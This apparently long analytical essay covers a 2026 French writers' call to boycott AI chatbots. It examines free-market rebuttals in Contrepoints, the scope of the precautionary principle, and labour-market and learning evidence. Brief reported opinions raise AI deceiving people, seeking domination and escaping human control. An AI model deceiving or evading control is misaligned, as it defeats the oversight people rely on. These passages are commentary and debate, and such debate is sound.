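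The environmental charge depends on competition for electricity. Carbon quotes the signatories as saying that data centres "captent l'électricité verte au détriment d'autres secteurs" (capture green electricity at the expense of other sectors), and so delay the decarbonisation those sectors need. The reasoning has several steps:

1. Data centres need a large and steady supply of power.
2. France can produce only so much low-carbon electricity at a given time.
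3. Power that goes to a data centre is not available for electric cars, heat pumps or factories that want to stop burning gas.
4. Those sectors therefore burn fossil fuels for longer, and the resulting emissions are partly due to AI even if the data centre itself runs on clean power.

This argument is more sophisticated than the usual complaint that AI pollutes because it uses a lot of electricity, which is fairly weak in France because nuclear power stations produce most of the electricity and emit very little carbon. The signatories' version can be true even if every data centre runs on nuclear power, but only if electricity is scarce. If France has power to spare, or can build new capacity quickly enough, a data centre doesn't take electricity away from a heat pump.

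Carbon writes that the signatories were worried "surtout" (above all) about the environment. That may be his own emphasis, since Sud Ouest's summary, which Ground News reproduces, mentions the threat to cognitive abilities before the threat to ecology.

Clubic described the aims differently in an article on 10 July, saying the signatories were denouncing the use of creative works without consent, the environmental consequences and the growing insecurity of creative jobs. Only the environment is clearly on both this list and Carbon's, though insecure creative jobs could be part of the wider fear about employment. Neither Carbon's summary nor Sud Ouest's mentions copyright. A call signed by so many writers might well mention it, but it was probably not the main point. The difference matters because AI firms could settle a complaint about copyright by paying writers for the use of their books,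 but the worries about young people's thinking and the electricity supply would remain.

### Who signed

Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022, was the most famous signatory, and her support for Mélenchon made it easy for opponents to place the whole list on the radical left. Hervé Le Tellier won the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, in 2020. Enki Bilal, a science-fiction comics artist, had already imagined a world in which all digital data suddenly disappears.

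Alexandre Basquin, a Communist senator, also fits the left-wing description. His presence among the signatories is a little odd, because they said they would not wait for lawmakers and he is a lawmaker. He can introduce a bill, but his party has few votes in the Senate, so he may have had as much reason as anyone to look for another way to pressure the government.

Françoise Nyssen is much harder to call a leftist. She ran the publishing house Actes Sud before becoming Macron's culture minister in 2017, and Macron has made attracting AI investment to France one of his causes. Her career as a publisher probably explains her signature better than party loyalty does.

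Gaspard Koenig is the person hardest to reconcile with the view that the call is a left-wing project. He founded GenerationLibre, a free-market think tank, in 2013, and later turned towards ecology. In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, he published *La Fin de l'individu* (The End of the Individual), based on his travels among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, in which he worried that people would let algorithms make their choices for them. This is a liberal objection because it concerns individual freedom, and it could lead someone with no hostility to markets to give up chatbots.

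## 19 June 2026: what Contrepoints answered

In his short rebuttal of 19 June, Carbon first discusses other people's petitions and the signatories' politics, and turns to the boycott only in the fourth paragraph.

### Petitions in the blood

Carbon begins by mocking people who love drafting a "texte grandiloquent" about some imminent danger. Of the recent petitions he lists, "Zapper Bolloré" (roughly "Switch off Bolloré") suits his purpose best. In it, people from the film industry called Canal+'s purchase of a stake in UGC a "prise de contrôle fasciste sur l'imaginaire collectif" (fascist takeover of the collective imagination).

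The word "fascist" comes from a different text than the June column. It is an exaggerated word for buying a third of a cinema chain, and it makes petitioners in general look silly. The phrases Carbon quotes from the June column are milder, and one of them, about data centres capturing green electricity, is a checkable claim.

Carbon has a reasonable argument behind the mockery. If the same people sign everything, their signatures are less informative, and readers may fairly discount them. But to show this he would have to find the same names on several lists, and he doesn't identify anyone who signed more than one. The Grasset and UGC campaigns also had a particular opponent in Vincent Bolloré, who controls both Canal+ and the group that owns Grasset. The boycott call had no such opponent and was addressed to the general public.

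Contrepoints seems to have become more open to petitions since June. By November, it had added a "Pétitions" heading to its news menu.

### Which signatories Carbon names

In Contrepoints, Carbon names three signatories, introducing Annie Ernaux as a follower of Mélenchon, Alexandre Basquin as a communist and Gaspard Koenig as a lapsed liberal. Clubic's report on the call the same day also named Ernaux, but its other three names were Enki Bilal, Hervé Le Tellier and Françoise Nyssen, a former minister.

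Of these six people, Ernaux and Basquin fit the label "gauchistes" in Carbon's title. Macron's former minister doesn't, and neither does Koenig, whom Carbon describes as an environmentalist, because a person can care about ecology without belonging to the radical left. Bilal and Le Tellier are much better known for their books than for their politics. Six names out of about 150 are a small and unrepresentative sample, but they are enough to show that the label doesn't fit everyone.

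Hostility to AI also exists well to the right of Contrepoints. In September, Boulevard Voltaire, a website that often attacks the left, published *L'IA vous inquiète ?* (Lombard, 2026), a book review whose summary calls AI a "monstre déshumanisant" (dehumanising monster) that people must urgently resist. That is stronger language than anything Carbon quotes from the signatories. The boycott is still not a cross-party campaign, since none of the six comes from that part of the right. But being left-wing isn't what makes people afraid of AI, so calling the signatories leftists doesn't answer their arguments.

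### What Article 5 requires

Carbon's main objection, made in a single sentence, is that the boycott and the demand for legislation amount to applying the precautionary principle, which he says "we know" to be "le plus grand frein à l'innovation" (the greatest brake on innovation). He gives no example, but links to another Contrepoints article about the principle as a threat to responsibility and the law.

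The objection depends on the wording of the precautionary principle. Parliament put a first version into ordinary law in 1995, in the Barnier law on the environment. Ten years later, under the right-wing president Jacques Chirac, it added an Environment Charter to the constitution. Article 5 of the Charter reads roughly, in English: where damage, although uncertain in the current state of scientific knowledge, could affect the environment in a serious and irreversible manner, public authorities shall, by applying the precautionary principle and within their own fields of responsibility, see to the implementation of risk assessment procedures and the adoption of provisional and proportionate measures, in order to avert the damage.

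Under the precautionary principle, the duty to act falls on public authorities, and only within their existing powers. In 2011 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled that mayors could not invoke the principle to regulate mobile phone masts, because that was the state's job. A 1999 report to the prime minister by the biologist Philippe Kourilsky and the jurist Geneviève Viney had proposed a much wider duty, falling on anyone with the power to start or stop an activity that might endanger others. That would have covered AI firms, though hardly their customers.

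The harm must also be environmental, serious and irreversible. In a 2013 case about a high-voltage power line, the Conseil d'État extended this slightly to include environmental damage that could seriously harm people's health. Lost jobs and badly written school essays are still well outside this definition.

Finally, the risk must be uncertain. IESF, the French federation of engineers and scientists, distinguishes between prudence, prevention and precaution. In French law, prevention concerns known risks, such as a factory discharging a recognised poison, while precaution concerns risks that scientists suspect but have not established. Article 5 requires assessment and provisional measures, which presumably means that authorities should reconsider when they know more.

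### Does a boycott apply the principle?

Article 5 applies to public authorities, so it doesn't cover someone who deletes ChatGPT. That person may also be acting out of boredom as much as concern for the environment. Competition also depends on customers being able to stop using a product. If Carbon wanted a constitutional basis for the boycott, Article 2 of the Charter would be a better one, since it gives everyone a duty to help preserve the environment.

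Carbon could reply that he means the precautionary principle in its everyday sense, as a habit of refusing new things until somebody proves them safe. People do use the phrase that way, and the signatories' talk of dykes suggests a similar attitude. But his complaint about innovation would then be much weaker. An official can stop an inventor by forbidding the invention, whereas when a neighbour gives up a chatbot, everyone else can still use it and the firm can try to win the neighbour back with a better product.

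A believer in free markets can still think the boycott is foolish, but that would take a different argument, namely that the tools do more good than harm to the people who would give them up.

The demand for legislation is a better target, because laws do bind other people. But most of the signatories' worries don't fall under Article 5, because unemployment, weaker thinking among the young and emotional dependence are not environmental damage. Only the charge about electricity comes close. Even there, the harm is not uncertain in the sense Article 5 requires, since scientists have established that burning fossil fuels warms the climate. The doubt is about whether France has spare electricity, which is not a question of climate science.

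Parliament doesn't need Article 5 to restrict a technology. In 2011, without relying on the precautionary principle, it permanently banned hydraulic fracturing, a way of extracting oil and gas by breaking up rock with pressurised fluid. Schuepbach Energy, an American company that had lost its exploration permits, challenged the law. It argued, among other things, that a permanent ban violated the principle, since Article 5 provides only for provisional measures. The Conseil constitutionnel dismissed this argument as irrelevant in 2013 and upheld the ban.

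Marine Le Pen, David Lisnard and Bruno Retailleau, three right and far-right candidates in the 2027 presidential election, want to abolish the principle if they win, as Cittone (2026), in *Marine Le Pen, David Lisnard et Bruno Retailleau*, reported on 4 December for the environmental outlet Vert. Carbon's view of precaution is therefore ordinary on the French right. But abolishing the principle would do little to prevent the laws the signatories want, because Parliament could set a minimum age for chatbots or tighten the rules on redundancies just as easily without Article 5.

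### The free-market case against precaution

Other liberals have made this argument more carefully than Carbon does in one sentence. The best version in Contrepoints is Guillou (2026), *L’Europe réglemente l’innovation avant de lui permettre d’exister*, published on 3 December. Guillou accepts that a market economy needs predictable law, clear responsibilities and fair competition, and that caution protects lives and freedoms. He objects when regulation becomes a condition for trying anything at all. Researchers work by making guesses and correcting them, whereas administrators want certainty before they decide. Nobody can know the effects of an invention before people have found out what it is for, so administrators who insist on certainty may take a very long time to decide.

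Guillou then argues that officials have good reason to be too cautious, because they will face questions about the harm they failed to prevent. An accident is visible, has a date, and gives the public somebody to blame, whereas nobody can measure the loss when an invention is never tried. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made the general point in 1850, in an essay on what is seen and what is not seen, and liberals have relied on it ever since.

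According to the Fondation Concorde (2015), a pro-business think tank, successive governments interpreted the precautionary principle in a "maximaliste" way because they feared being held responsible in matters of public health. Researchers and investors feared being blamed, even decades later, for consequences that nobody had foreseen. On this account, the principle can do damage even without bans, because cautious researchers and investors never begin. The think tank cites the sociologists Gérald Bronner and Étienne Géhin, who wrote a book on the "worrying" precautionary principle.

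Bernard Accoyer led the ruling party's deputies when the precautionary principle entered the constitution, and later became one of its fiercest opponents. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le principe de précaution fait de la résistance*, he complains that the principle is badly defined and people apply it to everything, including health. He would rather remove it, or at least have Parliament define its limits in a special law.

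Precautions also carry risks. If a hospital waits for complete proof before using software that finds tumours, it avoids the software's mistakes but misses the tumours that only the software would have found. A principle that told authorities to avoid every uncertain harm would therefore contradict itself, because it would forbid both using the software and banning it.

Guillou's example is the AI Act. Its obligations for "high-risk" systems should have applied from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, a simplifying regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Penalties have nonetheless applied since August, reaching up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and 15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Guillou reads the delay as an admission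 that lawmakers had written the rule before they knew what it covered. He adds that companies had spent two years preparing for a timetable that then changed.

He is right that this is a bad way to treat a young company, but it is weaker evidence that rules prevent inventions from existing. The high-risk category mainly covers uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, where institutions make decisions about people, and excludes most ordinary chatbot use. Officials did not stop consumer generative AI from reaching the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in France in 2022 without asking anyone's permission, and people had been using it for three and a half years when the signatories called for a boycott.

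The delay also makes the signatories' impatience easier to understand. Guillou notes that the European Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June, two days before Le Monde published the June column. The signatories may not have had that vote in mind when they wrote that they would not wait for lawmakers.

### The best reply

Defenders of the principle can answer that the critics are describing pre-emption. *Le principe de précaution* (2021), from the Fondation pour la recherche sur la biodiversité, distinguishes precaution from "préemption", which means imagining the worst case and taking radical action before the risk has even appeared, without assessing the danger or looking for a proportionate response. The foundation's example is Hong Kong in 1997, when the authorities set out to slaughter all poultry after the H5N1 bird flu virus appeared, to head off a human pandemic. Article 5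 supports the distinction, since it expressly requires assessment and a proportionate response.

The jurist Prieur considers precaution the age-old popular wisdom of preferring prudence to boldness that might be suicidal. He thinks "principle of prudence" would have been a better name. But a minister can't use popular wisdom to choose between two uncertain dangers, and Prieur leaves it to judges to decide what the principle means and how far it applies.

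*Entre l’épistémologie et le droit* (2010), an article in the journal *Éthique et économique*, examines the complaints that the principle reverses the burden of proof and that no legal wording can make it precise. The article accepts that the principle is hard to identify and that this shows in how courts apply it, but rejects the harsher conclusion that some jurists drew from this.

The foundation's distinction is correct as a reading of the law, but it only partly answers the Fondation Concorde, which complained about how frightened governments behave. If officials regularly take extreme measures and call them precaution, that problem remains even if they have misread Article 5. On the other hand, their fear predates the Charter. Three former ministers stood trial in 1999 over blood products contaminated with HIV, six years before the principle entered the constitution. Regardless of Article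 5, any minister who remembered that trial had a reason to be cautious.

Guillou's asymmetry can also work in the other direction. It depends on technology doing its harm in accidents that everyone can see, but the harms the signatories fear most are slow and spread across millions of people. If pupils gradually get worse at thinking for themselves, there will be no date for the damage and probably no official to blame. A government could ignore that harm as easily as it ignores the loss of an invention that was never made.

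### Human control, and AI at home

Carbon then concedes that, "certes" (admittedly), people must see to it that AI does not escape from man, its creator. This is awkward so soon after his attack on the precautionary principle. An AI that escaped human control would be a grave, uncertain and possibly irreversible danger, which is the sort of risk precaution is meant to address, even if Article 5 doesn't cover it. Whoever keeps watch will need some power to stop an AI firm before anything has gone wrong.

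Carbon also concedes something his opponents had hardly asked for, since critics on the French left generally distrust talk of runaway machines. On loss of control, he sounds closer to Elon Musk's 2023 open letter than the signatories do.

His last argument is that "brider l'IA chez nous" (restraining AI at home) is itself dangerous, because France can restrain only what happens in France while American and Chinese firms carry on. This is a serious objection to national legislation, though its strength depends on the evidence about investment, electricity and how far France already lags. It applies less obviously to the boycott, since a French student who gives up ChatGPT reduces an American company's sales in France. But the call also covers Mistral's assistant, and losing French customers would hurt Mistral, a French firm with foreign rivals, more than it would hurt OpenAI.

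### Delsol: fear it and welcome it

Nine days later Contrepoints published a rather different article, *Intelligence artificielle*, by Jean-Philippe Delsol (2026). Delsol is the site's director of publication, so his opinion carries more weight there than an ordinary contributor's. He begins, "Il faut craindre l'IA autant que s'en réjouir" (AI should be feared as much as welcomed), and says people must take the best from it and master the worst.

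Delsol compares AI to the fire that Prometheus stole from the gods, which let people cook and keep warm but could also destroy. His modern examples include the steam engine, Pasteur's vaccine and the atom, which led to Hiroshima as well as to nuclear power stations. He also mentions the smartphone, which he thinks children are addicted to. Carbon had listed the signatories' fear for the young without comment, and Delsol evidently has a similar fear about smartphones.

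He is more confident about jobs. Makers of stagecoaches, candles and typewriters disappeared, but he writes that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and the "canuts", the silk weavers of Lyon, were wrong, because mechanical looms raised productivity and purchasing power and shortened working hours instead of creating unemployment. The canuts are a poor example, since their 1831 revolt was mainly about a minimum rate of pay that merchants had refused to honour. They objected to who set the price of their work, a complaint that translators who now correct machine drafts for lower fees might share.

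Delsol warns against refusing technology by claiming that the Ottoman Empire rejected printing and collapsed as a result. This is a considerable simplification. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople around 1500, and the authorities licensed a press for Turkish books in the 1720s. The empire lasted almost two centuries after that. Historians can reasonably argue that slow adoption of printing held it back, but its collapse had many other causes.

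Delsol thinks AI "peut nous tromper et chercher à nous dominer" (can deceive us and seek to dominate us). He then describes it as a cold mechanism that processes data, can only simulate love or pain, has no conscience and cannot bear the consequences of its acts. He seems to find this reassuring, because such a machine cannot replace human beings, who are singular and free. But a machine can do damage without a conscience, and one that tried to dominate people would be more alarming without a conscience than with one.

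Carbon and Delsol both want France to use AI, but Delsol concedes more to the other side. Carbon mentions the danger in a single clause before a "but", whereas it makes up half of Delsol's thesis. Delsol also mentions that Washington had forbidden Anthropic to sell its most advanced products to foreigners, which limited what French customers could use and had nothing to do with French precaution.

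### Other voices in Contrepoints

Three days before Delsol's article, which warned that AI might try to dominate people, Contrepoints published a much calmer view by Michel Kelly-Gagnon, a Canadian free-market advocate. In *L'IA va-t-elle remplacer l'intelligence humaine ?*, Kelly-Gagnon (2026) says he finds chatbots extremely useful for planning trips and for work. He used one to do the initial research for the article and to draft some passages, most of which he then rewrote. He nevertheless maintains that AI is no more intelligent than a cat.

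Carbon (2026) returned to the subject on 2 November with *Les États dans les starting-blocks pour taxer l’IA*, which attacks governments that want to tax AI. Supporters present taxes on AI, robots and capital as a way to pay for the effects of job losses from automation. Carbon replies that workers would inevitably bear the cost. He is objecting here to something the state would do, so he avoids the confusion in his piece on the boycott.

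Delsol also returned to AI on 20 November. *Les Robots, le Pape, l'IA et nous* (Delsol, 2026) praises a short book of the same name by David Lisnard, one of the candidates who want to abolish the precautionary principle, and Romain Marsily. Lisnard and Marsily think the main danger is that people will give up thinking because AI does it for them, more than that AI will come to think as humans do. Delsol agrees that AI could make people lazy and lead them into "servitude volontaire" (voluntary servitude), but thinks it could also give them time, deepen their knowledge and help doctors save lives. In June he had told readers to fear AI as much as they welcomed it, but he now writes that there is no need to be afraid of it and that it is only one more technological revolution after writing, printing and the internet.

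Lisnard and Marsily's worry closely resembles the signatories' fear for young people's cognitive abilities. The two sides disagree about who should respond. Delsol wants families and schools to teach children to think critically, and wants to stop the state from seizing AI to manage people's lives, while the signatories want laws. But a parent who took Delsol's warning seriously might well keep a teenager away from chatbots for a few years, which is much of what the June column asked for.

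### Koenig's liberal objection

Carbon calls Koenig an "ex-prétendu libéral", suggesting that he was never a real liberal. The charge appeared again on 28 June in Atlantico, where Lepeltier (2026), in *Gaspard Kœnig ou la trahison du libéralisme*, accused him of turning his back on modernity by trying to tie environmentalism to liberalism, and of opening the way to a poorer and less free society. Lepeltier objects to Koenig's ecology, but Koenig's liberal objection to AI is older and doesn't depend on that ecology.

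Koenig worked it out while travelling in 2019. He went from Cambridge and Oxford through the United States, China and Israel to Copenhagen and Paris, and interviewed 125 researchers, investors, officials, artists and others who work with AI, according to ForkLog's *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*. When the resulting book, *La Fin de l'individu*, came out, Enjalbert (2019) presented him in Philosophie Magazine as a liberal philosopher who saw AI threatening free will everywhere he went.

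The book is mostly about algorithms that recommend things. A system learns what a person likes and proposes a route, a film or a partner. The suggestions are usually good, so accepting them is comfortable. Accepting one does no harm, but somebody who accepts them all has stopped deliberating, even though nobody forced them to. *Vive l'arbitre libre*, a review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, gives a difficult case. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that AI could have helped him discover his homosexuality earlier, which might have spared him a good deal of suffering. Koenig defends a right to wander, to live on the margins and to disagree, even against benefits of that sort, and calls for a European manifesto to protect such freedoms.

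An economic liberal can answer that people who follow recommendations are choosing to follow them, and that it is paternalistic to tell them their choices don't count. Koenig needs a way to distinguish a person who sensibly takes advice from one who has surrendered to it, which is hard to do and even harder to write into law.

Generative AI makes the worry more pressing, because a chatbot can supply an opinion and the words for it as well as a choice of film. Koenig has kept this worry separate from the fear of rebellious machines. In 2023, Koenig wrote about Musk's letter and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, asking what people ought to fear. Koenig described the letter's signatories as mainly afraid of a conscious AI breaking free of its creators and destroying life on earth. The comparison with Wikipedia in the ForkLog interview suggests a more ordinary danger. Wikipedia's editors argue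 in public, while a chatbot usually offers a single finished answer, which someone who values disagreement has reason to dislike even when the answer is good.

A consumer boycott fits this objection fairly well, because it forces nobody and each person who joins has to choose deliberately. Koenig may equally have signed because of the environment, given his later politics. The demand for laws is harder to reconcile with his liberalism, but he has never thought that markets can do without laws. In 2018 his think tank, GenerationLibre, proposed that people should own their personal data, so that technology firms would have to negotiate for it.

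## What is known about jobs and thinking

The signatories of the June column feared that AI would eliminate millions of jobs and weaken young people's thinking. Economists can check the first fear against payroll and hiring records, at least up to 2026. Research on learning is less complete, with some good classroom trials but very little on the effects of months or years of use.

### Exposed jobs and lost jobs

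Most of the very large numbers about AI and work measure exposure. Researchers break an occupation into tasks, judge which ones AI could do or speed up considerably, and combine the scores. A job can therefore be highly exposed even if everyone who does it is still employed.

Economists at the French Treasury reviewed this research in the month of the boycott call. In *L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l'emploi ?*, Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026) found estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI ranging from 5% to 60%. The range is wide partly because some researchers count only jobs that AI might take over, while others also count jobs in which it would mostly help.

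Arquié and colleagues estimate that generative AI could already automate 3.8% of the content of work in France, and up to 16.3% within two to five years. These are shares of tasks, so the second figure doesn't mean that one job in six will disappear. They also estimate that AI could automate more than 30% of the tasks in over 40% of occupations if AI agents come into wide use.

About 4.5 million French employees hold the jobs most exposed to generative AI, according to a ranking by economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France, reported by Loupia (2026) in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*. Bookkeepers, administrative staff and secretaries are the most exposed. Women hold nearly 63% of the 4.5 million jobs, compared with 49.5% of all employees' jobs. It is therefore fair to say that "millions" of French jobs are exposed, but the figure does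 not measure job losses.

Forecasts of job losses based on exposure to automation have a poor record. In 2013 Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers, estimated that computers could automate 47% of American jobs within a decade or two, but nothing close to that had happened by the early 2020s. Their failure shows that one can infer little about employment from what a machine can do. It is little assurance that jobs are safe now, however, because AI can do far more than the software of 2013 could.

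Exposure to AI can even increase employment. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employers need more people. Chopard and colleagues cite estimates from OpenAI suggesting that demand for software and graphic design responds strongly to price, while demand for fire-fighting does not. Yet young people's employment has fallen most visibly in computing, in France as well as the United States, even though this reasoning implies that software developers should be fairly safe.

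### Fewer beginners in American payrolls

The best-known study of actual employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) at Stanford. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and looked at how employment changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

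They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The headline 19% gap comes from comparing these two results, since 89 is 19% less than 110. The fall in employment came mostly from employers hiring fewer young workers, not from a fifth of them losing their jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell.

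The age pattern is one of the better reasons to suspect AI. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the same exposed occupations, so these occupations were not simply in decline. The fall was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, with no similar fall where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Beginners tend to do the standard, well-documented tasks they learned in their studies, which language models do well.

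But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured an effect of AI, and their own checks give good reasons for caution:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose prospects may have worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. When the researchers allow for education, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from about 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it drops to 6, which could be chance.
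- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Young workers in them have lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020, but some 13 of those points only reversed the boom.
- The gap is much smaller in official surveys. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data, which contain too many large firms and exposed occupations.

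Interest rates are another possible cause, because they rose in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford group accepted that interest rates affect employment in general but doubted that they explain why beginners in particular fared so badly. The gap has also kept growing, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates peaked.

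Other American research is more reassuring. Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail* (2026) reported that Yale's Budget Lab saw no break in national employment statistics 33 months after ChatGPT's release, except among computing workers under 30. Those data end in August 2025, so they miss most of the last year of the Stanford series. *L'IA était censée frapper de plein fouet les jeunes diplômés*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes research on young graduates from 2022 to 2026 in which most differences between groups were not statistically significant. There may have been no effect, or the numbers may have been too small to detect one. Unemployment figures would also not count a graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop.

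### Denmark: the same decline, but not at the firms using AI

Unlike the Stanford group, Danish researchers had data on which employers and workers used chatbots. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, all in eleven exposed occupations, including journalism, teaching, accountancy and software. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after the tools arrived.

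Two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers could rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 2% in either direction. Even daily users and people who said they saved a lot of time earned no more than others. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, which helps explain why pay and hours had changed so little.

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and kept just as many young people as those that did not. This weakens the case that AI caused the decline, because firms that had adopted chatbots should have been the first to replace beginners with them.

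Comparing AI adopters with non-adopters would miss some of AI's effects on jobs. A firm might stop recruiting because its managers expect AI to do the work later, even if they have not bought anything yet. A translation agency can lose work because its clients use AI, whether or not the agency does. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and chatbots have become much more capable since then.

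The American and Danish results contradict each other less than they seem to. The Stanford group compares occupations and finds that beginners are losing ground in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compare employers within such occupations and find that AI use makes no difference. Both can be right if AI affects whole occupations at once, or if something other than AI is hurting these occupations. Nobody has yet found data that settle which explanation is correct.

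### Hiring in France

French findings are similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France on 8 October 2026, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist more of the tasks. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

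Permanent hiring of young workers is falling in occupations exposed to AI, according to research covering more than 1,500 occupations, reported in Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *L'IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) gives the fall in the most exposed occupations as 28%, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts it at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

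This matters in France because landlords and banks often require a permanent contract. But 75,000 fewer hires does not mean that 75,000 jobs were lost, since employers also have fewer positions to fill when employees stay in their jobs. People looking for work suffer most from this. Some people who missed out on a permanent contract will have taken temporary work instead.

Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) stresses that jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. If employers are reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet, some of the apparent effect of AI is really due to remote work. The Stanford group tested this in the American data and found that remote work explained little of the gap, but other researchers, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more.

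Insee, the national statistics institute, found in *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026) that employment was falling in computing activities in both France and the United States. In France it fell by 3% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Chopard and colleagues reproduce the breakdown by age, in which job losses among workers under 30 exceeded the net decline because employment in the other age groups grew slightly.

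Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 also rose from 19.1% to 21.1% in the year to early 2026. This rise is weak evidence about AI, because young people often have temporary contracts and usually suffer first when the economy slows.

Job advertisements provide more recent evidence, but it is harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, employers posted about 25,000 fewer advertisements than expected with France Travail, the public employment service, according to research by the credit insurer Coface. Le Fil IA's *25 000 offres d’emploi en moins en France* (2026), the source for these findings, is a summary of a press article. AI agents wrote the summary and nobody read it before publication, so the details deserve some caution. Advertisements in human resources were 42.8% below the average trend. Advertisements asking for one to two years' experience fell by 19.4%, compared with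 14% for those asking for less than a year, so complete beginners may not be the only people affected. Coface's researchers said it was too early to attribute the decline to AI.

### Ebra and the problem of motives

The regional press group Ebra blamed AI for its plan to cut 400 jobs, which seems at first to be the direct evidence that the statistics lack. The green MP Voynet asked the government around the start of July, in *Groupe EBRA et IA*, whether France should accept AI taking over editing, proofreading, fact-checking and the ranking of news, and whether journalists should have to train the systems that would replace them.

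The culture minister, Catherine Pégard, instead called the plans at Ebra and another regional group, Centre France, a symptom of the press's wider difficulties. Online platforms take a growing share of the money that news generates, and young people get their news in other ways.

Both explanations can be partly true. A newspaper group that is losing money has to cut costs, and its managers may think AI lets them run the papers with fewer editors. Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how many jobs Ebra would have cut without it, and even the managers may not know that.

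Employers also have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, since investors would rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that it is losing readers. Chopard and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American business leaders in which 59% said their firms gave AI as an explanation for hiring freezes. The survey came from a company that sells CV templates, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Even if one takes employers at their word, AI accounted for only 4.5% to 6.2% of the redundancies announced in the United States in 2025.

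### The free-market reply: new work replaces old

Free-market writers such as Delsol answer that stagecoach makers disappeared too, and that people found other work. Chopard and colleagues broadly support this. They cite a review of four decades of research, which concluded that new technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed. They also cite work by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that about 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

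The Swiss business federation economiesuisse argues in *L'IA détruit des emplois ?* (2026) that AI creates more first jobs than it destroys. It was responding to a report by the recruitment site jobs.ch, which found that vacancies for young people had fallen 32% since late 2022. The federation is right that such a fall doesn't prove AI is responsible, but a net gain in first jobs is a much stronger claim, and the French, Danish and American evidence gives it little support. In Denmark, AI did create new work, such as checking what chatbots write, but mostly as extra tasks for people who already had jobs.

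It is harder to say how quickly new jobs replace old ones and who gets the new jobs. Autor's 60% accumulated over almost eighty years, too slowly to be much help to someone graduating in 2026. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. Wages caught up later, so Delsol's claim that mechanical looms raised purchasing power is correct in the long run, but a weaver could have worked a whole career before that happened.

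A closer precedent is the automation of telephone operating in the United States, once one of the most common jobs for young women. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities before and after their exchanges became automatic in the 1920s and 1930s. Later generations of young women were just as likely to have a job, because they found other work, such as typing and restaurant jobs. But the operators themselves were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who were working often had lower-paid jobs.

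This supports the free-market position for society as a whole, but also the signatories' fear for the people directly affected. With AI, though, employers seem so far to be protecting existing staff and turning away newcomers. That could cause trouble later, since an accountancy firm that hires no beginners will eventually run short of experienced accountants.

Chopard and colleagues cite simulations for France by Bocquet in which workers' slow moves to new jobs wiped out 40% of the economic benefit of industrial robots. Training can reduce this loss, but it takes time. France still has some time, since only about 18% of its firms used AI in 2025. It may not have very long, since Banque de France (2026) found that among euro-area firms investing in AI, AI's average share of total investment rose from 5.9% to 11.6%.

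### Learning with a chatbot, and then without it

The 2025 edition of the Baromètre du numérique, a large annual survey for the French authorities, found that about three-quarters of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with about a third of the population. The interviews date from 2024, so both figures are probably higher now. The signatories say that the young use it "to excess", but these figures can't establish that, because they include anyone who has used it, whether to test their Spanish vocabulary or to write every essay.

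The philosopher Anne Alombert discusses the broader worry in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), which describes AI as a technology that changes people psychologically and socially, as well as a source of risks and opportunities. Whether AI weakens thinking is partly an experimental question, and the most useful experiments let some people learn with AI and then test everyone without it.

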